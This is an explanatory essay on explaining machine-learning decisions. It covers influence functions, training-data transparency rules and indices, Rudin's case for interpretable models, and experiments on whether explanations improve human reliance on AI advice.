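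*Influence functions* estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. If z is a training example and t is a test case, removing z changes the error on t by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the error. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the error on z would change if each parameter rose slightly. The *Hessian* H describes how sharply the average error over the training data curves as the parameters move away from their trained values. Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇L(z), which gives the direction in which the parameters would move if z were removed. H⁻¹ turns this into a distance, which is longer where the error curves gently and shorter where it curves sharply. ∇L(t) then converts the movement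 into a change in the error on t. A positive result means that z helped the model get t right.

A very small model shows how close the approximation can be. Suppose a lender has five past borrowers, three who repaid (1) and two who defaulted (0), and predicts the average, 0.6, for every applicant. The error is half the squared gap between the prediction and the truth, so H is 1. For an applicant who would repay, the error is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08 and the gradient is −0.4. For a past borrower who defaulted, the gradient is 0.6. The formula predicts that removing one defaulter would change the applicant's error by 1/5 × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.048. Actually removing the defaulter raises the average to 0.75 and lowers the error to about 0.031, a change of about −0.049.

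The calculation requires a lot of computation for a neural network. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing H out by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇L(t) in many steps that each require less computation, but their method still needs a gradient for every training example.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upward in every direction. Deep networks usually stop training where the loss is still sloping or is nearly flat in some directions, and there H may have no usable inverse. Adding a constant to H fixes this, but the size of the constant affects the answer. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The right answer is also hard to define, because training is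 partly random. If the lender removes one loan and retrains with a new random seed, the seed may well change the applicant's score more than the missing loan does.

Two methods from 2025 deal with this randomness in opposite ways. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes the random choices of one training run and calculates how a small change in each example's weight would have carried through every step of that run. It predicts the effect of removing examples much more accurately than earlier methods, but it has to calculate back through all of training separately for each output. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, estimates how a change in the data would shift the range of outputs across many seeds. According to their analysis, influence functions approximate this shift even when the error isn't bowl-shaped, which may explain why they are sometimes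 useful for deep networks. A refused applicant would presumably want to know about the network that refused them, while a lender deciding which data to collect should care more about the average over seeds.

Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, had also chosen to explain one particular run, with a much simpler method:

1. During training, record how much each weight changes after every batch, and add the size of the change to a running total for each example in the batch.
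2. When the network makes a decision, find the weight with the strongest activation.
3. Show the user the training example with the highest total for that weight.

They call this the most *responsible* example. The method needs a separate total for every pair of weight and example, or 50 billion numbers for a million weights and 50,000 loans. It also treats all the examples in a batch as equally responsible, and it attributes a decision to a single weight when the decision may depend on thousands. Khadivpour and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction is a complicated combination of activations, and suggest looking at several important weights instead.

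The researchers tested the method first on a secondary model and then on people. The secondary model received explanations rather than producing them. Given an explanation and the original input, which was a small photograph or a film review, it had to predict whether the primary model's answer was right. In the second test, 300 online workers saw larger photographs with explanations from two methods at a time and guessed which of five classes the network had chosen.

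| Explanation | Secondary model, photographs | Secondary model, film reviews | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most responsible example | 64.1% | 74.7% | 62.6% |
| Influence functions | 61.2% | Not tested | 50.2% |
| Most similar example from the predicted class | 58.2% | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| LIME | Not tested | Not tested | 56.2% |
| SHAP | Not tested | Not tested | 55.4% |
| GradCAM | Not tested | Not tested | 54.8% |
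| None | 58.6% | 68.6% | Not tested |

The most responsible example helped the secondary model most, but people did slightly better with the most similar example, which depends on the network only through the class it predicted. In this test, a picture of a dog is a strong hint that the network answered "dog", however much that picture had contributed to training. The network was wrong about roughly half of the images, so people who ignored the explanations and named what they saw would have scored around 50%. The results suggest that example images are easier to use than heatmaps, but not that people learned anything about the training process from the examples.

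### What developers publish

All these methods require access to the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Outsiders usually have neither and must rely on what the developer publishes.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions, such as why and how people collected it and what is missing. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a similar document for models, covering intended uses and accuracy for different groups of people. A datasheet for the lender's records might reveal that the lender had approved all 50,000 borrowers in them, because rejected applicants never had a loan to repay. No secondary model would show this, since it can only imitate what the network does. But many developers don't write these documents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary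 of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a large analysis of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card.

A few developers publish nearly everything, including the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the training data, code and parameters of its OLMo language models. The institute's tool OLMoTrace (2025) searches trillions of words of training text within seconds and shows passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, because the model might have written the same words without it. An answer can also depend on texts that share none of its wording.

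The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must name large public datasets, describe their web crawlers, and list the internet domains that make up the top 10% by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Providers report the total amount of data only within three very broad ranges, and do not have to disclose the mix of sources. They have to disclose little about licensed data, and must name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known.

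The obligation took effect in August 2025, with enforcement a year later and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft answered a question about whether training had used public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

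The threat of fines seems to have increased the number of summaries more than their quality. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list that two of the same researchers help to maintain, now has 80 summaries and names another 46 models that appear to need one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while several small open projects get an A. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes providers because none had named the specific websites they crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used. The scoring method counts optional fields as required, so a low grade doesn't prove that a provider broke the law.

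The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered copyright as well as security.

A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks how much companies disclose about building, releasing and monitoring their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data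 overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities.

Part of the fall is due to changes in method. The 2025 edition used new items and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

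### Disclosed but not understood

The index measures how much a company has published, so a high score is little evidence that anyone understands the resulting model. If the lender put its code, seed and all 50,000 records online, experts could retrain the same network and check the data for errors, which would be valuable. But they would still struggle to explain why this network refuses an applicant whom another network would accept. The applicant could do even less with the files, and would get more use from a page explaining where the records came from and whom they left out.

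A summary can also be easy to read but contain too little to act on. The AI Accountability Lab found phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a certain date. A newspaper publisher can understand such a sentence and still not know whether the data included its articles. This is why the lab grades usefulness separately.

Developers most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding more. xAI did so when it sued to stop a Californian law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that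 the judge objected to xAI's reliance on generalisations and hypotheticals about the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish statements under the law, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes them as broad and general.

The trade-secret argument is fairly convincing for the exact data mix and filtering methods, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for a list of the main sources. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM also has more reason to. It sells mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies of this kind got about five times as many points as others for disclosing what went into their models. Developers may also fear lawsuits, though they have less reason to say so in public. Wan and colleagues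 note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

Privacy is a better reason in the lender's case, because the training data are other people's financial records, and removing the names may not hide who they are. Security is another reason. An attacker who knows which websites a developer crawls can plant text there to influence the next model, and a fraudster who knows which past loans the lender learned from can imitate the good ones.

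These objections apply mostly to publication, so a developer could meet many of them by giving an independent auditor confidential access. The auditor could retrain the network with other seeds and report how many applicants would get a different decision, without revealing any borrower's record.

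## Are the two requirements enough, or is an interpretable model better?

A model can meet both requirements and still be too complex for anyone to follow. Suppose a lender trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of past loans and then vote. The forest has 500 trees and uses only income and debt ratio, and the lender publishes its code, random seed and records. Applicants know what the features mean, and anyone can train the same forest again. But if each tree is ten questions deep, checking one decision by hand takes 5,000 comparisons and yields only a vote count, such as 262 to 238. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) describes the same problem in boosted trees, another kind of collection, where each tree is readable but the predictions come from many trees interacting.

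With only two features, the lender could at least plot the forest's decisions on a chart of income against debt ratio, where applicants could find their own result. With ten features, the lender couldn't draw such a chart, but the forest would still meet both requirements.

Now suppose an employee finds a sheet of paper in a drawer with these rules:

- Refuse anyone with more than two late payments.
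- Refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 0.45 and an income below 30,000.
- Approve everyone else.

Nobody knows who wrote the rules in the list or what data they came from, so the list fails the second requirement. Yet any applicant can predict the decision and see what would change it. In Lipton's terms, the list is simulatable, unlike the forest. But the applicant can't find out whether 0.45 comes from 50,000 loans or from a guess. A transparent learning process gives people grounds to trust or reject a rule, but it doesn't help them follow it. Understandable features don't guarantee that people can follow a rule either, but without such features, following the sums is of little use, as with the loan formula written in principal components.

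The definition also doesn't require fidelity. If the lender used published code to fit a small tree to its neural network, the tree could meet both requirements and still agree with the network on only 60% of applicants. To fix the definition, one would have to add that a person can work through the secondary model and that it has high fidelity to the primary one.

### Which model do the requirements apply to?

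The definition mentions two models but doesn't specify which must meet the requirements. They seem to apply to the primary model, because they come from work by Lipton and by Roscher and colleagues on models that make predictions. On this reading, the lender's forest qualifies for a secondary model because its features and training are open. Neither a network trained on raw pixels nor a secret commercial score qualifies.

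If the requirements apply to the secondary model instead, they are easy to meet. LIME's procedure is public, so a LIME explanation of a secret scoring model could meet them as long as its features had plain names. The applicant would learn which features affected the score, but not whether the company had trained the scoring model on sound records.

Since the formula has no known author, nobody can settle which reading is correct. The most useful reading seems to be that the first requirement applies to the secondary model, which the applicant reads, and the second applies to both the secondary model and the network. The lender should be able to justify the records used to train its network and choices such as the background data for SHAP.

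### Rudin's argument

Rudin would rather avoid secondary models, at least for high-stakes decisions. If a secondary model matched the primary model completely, the lender could use it and discard the primary model, so any secondary model that accompanies a black box must be wrong in some cases. An interpretable model doesn't have this problem, because its calculation is the explanation. If it is also as accurate as the black box, then keeping the black box and adding a secondary model only introduces error and gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

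This argument works well against global surrogates like TREPAN's trees. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because a statement like "an income of 45,000 would have been enough" can be exactly true. Rudin replies that counterfactuals don't help people who have information the model lacks. For example, COMPAS, the American rearrest score, doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects many don't know they have to. If they could read the formula, they would see the omission.

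The argument depends on interpretable models being as accurate as black boxes, and many people assume they aren't. DARPA's call for proposals illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart, but Rudin points out that the chart had no units and wasn't based on data. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more. In 2018 FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for credit risk and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and that one, from a team that included Rudin, won a prize.

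Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. Many different models are often about equally accurate on the same data, which is also what makes predictive multiplicity possible. Rudin calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This makes it plausible that a good simple model exists, but doesn't prove it, and finding one can be hard. For a list of rules, the search minimises

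(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, uses mathematical theorems to skip most of the lists, and it found the best one for a dataset from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

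### Three rules against COMPAS

That list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin found that the two had similar rates of correct predictions and errors on the Broward County data. The extra factors also create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

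This is good evidence that courts gain little from a secret score, but weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because COMPAS is not a complex machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Rudin also cites other studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. But this may be partly because reoffending is hard to predict from such records with any method.

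### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective. A hospital that followed the rule and sent patients with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

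The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and chose logistic regression instead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the asthma problem could have been fixed, but the researchers were more worried about other dangerous patterns they couldn't see.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model:

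risk score = base value + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₇(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that training fits to the data, and a doctor can view it as a graph. Ten of the 56 terms combine two features and appear as heat maps. The graphs showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably for similar reasons. Doctors can repair the model by setting such a term to zero or redrawing its curve.

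The additive model was also accurate. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this data, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model.

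A SHAP chart of the neural network might well have revealed the asthma pattern too, but it would have been harder to remove the pattern from the network or to be sure that there were no others. The rule-based system didn't reliably show what the network had learned. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those problems until they showed up in the additive model.

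The case also shows what the second requirement contributes. The graph shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but readers need to know how hospitals treated the patients to see why that is dangerous. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the unrepaired model would be good for a health insurer, which presumably wants to know what will happen under normal care. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatments.

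### Is there still a trade-off?

Newer comparisons cover hundreds of datasets. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tests models on four collections of tables like the lender's. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues used. CatBoost builds boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and RealMLP is a neural network. TabICLv2 is a *tabular foundation model*, a large pretrained network that takes a new dataset as examples and predicts without further training. The table shows each model's average accuracy.

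| Collection | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | RealMLP | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 83.9% |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well when the EBM is compared with boosted trees and the neural network. The EBM nearly matched CatBoost on two collections and was behind by 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points on the others. But the foundation model, TabICLv2, beat it on every collection. The EBM averaged 81.0% over all 386 tests, and TabICLv2 averaged 84.5%. A gap of that size would mean about 350 more mistakes for every 10,000 loan applicants.

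The gap might be smaller for the lender, because Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training records per dataset, and foundation models do especially well on small datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found this in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 250,000 training records. But even with larger datasets included, interpretable models didn't come first. After tuning, the four best individual models on the full benchmark were two neural networks and two kinds of boosted trees. The most accurate system combined many different models, which makes it even harder to follow than the lender's forest.

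Even if interpretable models perform worse on average, the lender may not have to accept worse performance. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions like the lender's, so the lender would have to test several interpretable models on its own loans. The paper also found that methods designed to produce very compact models take considerably longer to train.

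Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The lender could then decide whether any real gain in accuracy is worth the loss of readability, which is hard to do with only a general belief about trade-offs.

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method is meant to narrow the gap. It fits a linear formula to the foundation model's predictions, then adjusts the formula for each new case using up to 400 similar records. This resembles LIME, except that the formula, a secondary model, makes the final prediction in place of the primary one. The method's average accuracy was 1.1 percentage points below TabICLv2's. The weights show exactly how the formula reached its score, but not how the foundation model selected the similar records. Even a feature with a weight of zero may have affected that selection.

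### When an interpretable model isn't an option

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables with meaningful features. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. One might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training data. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on, and their explanations list the resemblances that determined the result. But a person can't follow the layers that calculate the resemblances, so it may be unclear whether the colour or the shape of the head mattered. Concept bottleneck models have a similar limit.

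There is no known way to build a language model that is interpretable by design. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only option for language models and other foundation models. For such systems, the alternative to a flawed explanation may be no explanation, or not using the system for that decision, though this doesn't make post-hoc methods more accurate.

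Interpretable models can also become too large to read, and then they have some of the same problems as the forest of 500 trees. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, and its AUC of 0.783 practically matched that of boosted trees. But they consider it infeasible for experts to examine so many graphs carefully. Instead, they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk, and they estimate that usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. A doctor can check a prediction this way, but a dangerous pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among thousands of terms.

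Sometimes people need to understand a system that is already in use. If the lender's network refused someone last year, a rule list that replaced it would explain future decisions but not that one. Journalists who investigate a secret score can't replace it. They have to study its outputs, and a secondary model is one way to do so, although ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS shows how easily such a model can mislead. Rudin's argument is strongest when an organisation is choosing a new model, and is less useful to people who must examine an existing one.

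### Does the decision need an explanation, or the technology?

Both the definition and Rudin's alternative start from the model. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that this is a mistake, because the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, a bank should explain why it refused a loan, whether a person or a machine made the decision, but nobody needs a justification for a computer's move in the board game Go.

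Robbins worries that a general rule would block useful systems. His examples include software that detects cardiac arrest from the sound of emergency calls. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He thinks people should judge it by its accuracy. He makes a similar argument about software that identifies cancerous moles, since a positive result only leads to a biopsy.

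The basic point is convincing, and it fits Rudin's focus on high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also separates high-stakes uses from low-stakes ones such as online advertising. But the stakes are easy to underestimate. If the software wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the patient may not get a biopsy and the cancer may spread. Robbins himself mentions the concern that emergency operators might start to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one.

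His other main argument, a catch-22, is that an explanation helps someone judge a decision only if that person already knows which considerations are acceptable. But in that case, Robbins argues, programmers could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

The asthma case is a good reply to this. Asthma is an acceptable consideration when predicting deaths from pneumonia, so a list of approved considerations would have included it. But the model wrongly treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Doctors could recognise this mistake when they saw it, without having listed every possible mistake in advance. Robbins accepts that explanations can also reveal considerations nobody had thought of, which experts could then test and add to an ordinary program.

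Programmers who wrote such a program would still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration. The lender may know that income, debt and late payments are all legitimate reasons to refuse a loan, but it needs data on past loans to set their weights. Robbins leaves out models that are interpretable from the start and compares opaque machine learning with rules that people write by hand. CORELS and additive models learn from data, like opaque models, but people can check the result, as they can with handwritten rules.

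## Do explanations help people trust a system when they should?

Interpretable models and secondary models both give loan officers a way to spot mistakes, but only experiments with people can show whether officers then spot more of them.

Many researchers ask participants how much they trust a system, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Participants can report more trust without relying on the system more appropriately. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from the neural network, and the advice is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. The table shows three invented outcomes.

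| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 74 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 74 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 90 |

With the persuasive explanation, the officer accepts 86 pieces of advice instead of 74 and would probably report more trust. But the officer accepts six more correct pieces and six more wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. With the informative explanation, the officer accepts only 78 pieces of advice but gets 90 decisions right, more than the network gets right alone.

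An experiment must include some wrong advice to show whether explanations help people judge advice or just make them agree with it more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot study that used only correct advice, which it acknowledges as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree more often will raise accuracy. Asking people how much they trust a system can't show the difference either. In preliminary results from a review of 229 papers, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* finds that researchers often measure reliance by behaviour but usually measure trust by asking people, and that they make limited use of standardised scales.

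### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York City apartment prices with help from a linear formula that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

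The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for an apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-feature formula reported in theirs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, although copying them would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate.

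The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its predicted price was $700,000 higher than it would have been with one bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

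In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the weights no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights again corrected the model less if they had not been warned, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

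These results are a problem for Rudin's alternative as well as for secondary models, because the formula was about as interpretable as a model can be. However, the participants were laypeople who were new to the model. The researchers had spotted the flaw by looking at the weight for bathrooms, and so knew what kind of apartment to invent. A readable model may therefore help most when experts study it before anyone uses it, as the doctors in Caruana and colleagues' study did with the graph for asthma.

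### More convincing when right, and when wrong

In many earlier experiments, explanations seemed to help people make better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. In one, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0%, and people helped by the AI with 74.6%. In such a case, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often, but the AI alone would still be more accurate.

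Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 online workers. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Workers who judged reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it just by copying the AI.

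People working alone were right about beer reviews 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence score. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table.

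The researchers also showed people evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, even when a person had written or selected the explanations. Many workers liked these explanations anyway. On beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's help as useful when it came with human-selected explanations, compared with 57% when it came with the confidence figure alone.

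Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the workers may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, partly because people may treat them as a sign of competence without weighing their content. Afroogh and colleagues cite experimental evidence for this. They recommend interfaces that make people check advice before accepting it, for instance by asking why it might be wrong.

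More recent experiments have had similar results. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanation interfaces raised both trust and over-reliance. Participants who trusted the system more were less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out. By contrast, participants who scored higher on a test of their understanding of the features also made better decisions. This partly supports the requirement that features be understandable, although these participants may simply have been more attentive.

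*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations that differed in how persuasive they were. The style affected how often people followed the AI but had no significant effect on accuracy. The most extreme version seemed to put some people off. People followed the AI more on the dataset where its predictions were better, so they weren't following it blindly.

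### Clinicians

Bad advice can mislead doctors too, even though they know much more about their subject than online workers do about apartment prices. In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased model, with and without image explanations. Clinicians became significantly less accurate when the model was biased, for example against elderly or obese patients, according to *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on AI and urological images. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration cite another experiment in which people reading medical images did worse when a computer's marks were deliberately put in the wrong places.

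Correct advice helps, but it is less clear that explanations add much. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last gain was not statistically significant, and since the conditions came in that order, practice may have contributed to it.

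The review rated only 15.7% of its studies as having a low risk of bias, and several of these measured opinions. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated GradCAM's maps highly for trust and understandability, but a survey can't show whether the maps improve diagnoses. In another study, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME's and reported more trust and better understanding, but a radiologist might well choose differently.

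### Averages over many experiments

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments. To compare results across different tasks, researchers often use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If loan officers working alone score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means officers with AI score about 75 on average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Their new analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. AI agents did most of the work this time, including searching for papers and extracting results. The researchers checked the agents' work only on a small scale.

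| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever is better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Role of explanations | No significant effect | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Results varied widely between experiments. In the 2026 analysis, the second comparison is less certain than the first because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

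The new finding on explanations is statistically strong (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They compared experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also tested many factors besides explanations without correcting for the number of tests. The finding concerns gains over people working alone, which were largest where the AI was better than the people. In those cases, an explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more would also produce gains, which was Bansal and colleagues' objection to earlier experiments.

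*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations and found that adding an explanation improved people's performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so the choice between a counterfactual and a list of weighted features, for example, may matter less than the research on methods suggests.

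*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. This is clearly above zero but small, as differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. The correlation doesn't measure whether the systems deserved to be trusted, and a higher correlation would be worse if they didn't.

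### Losing a court case with an explanation

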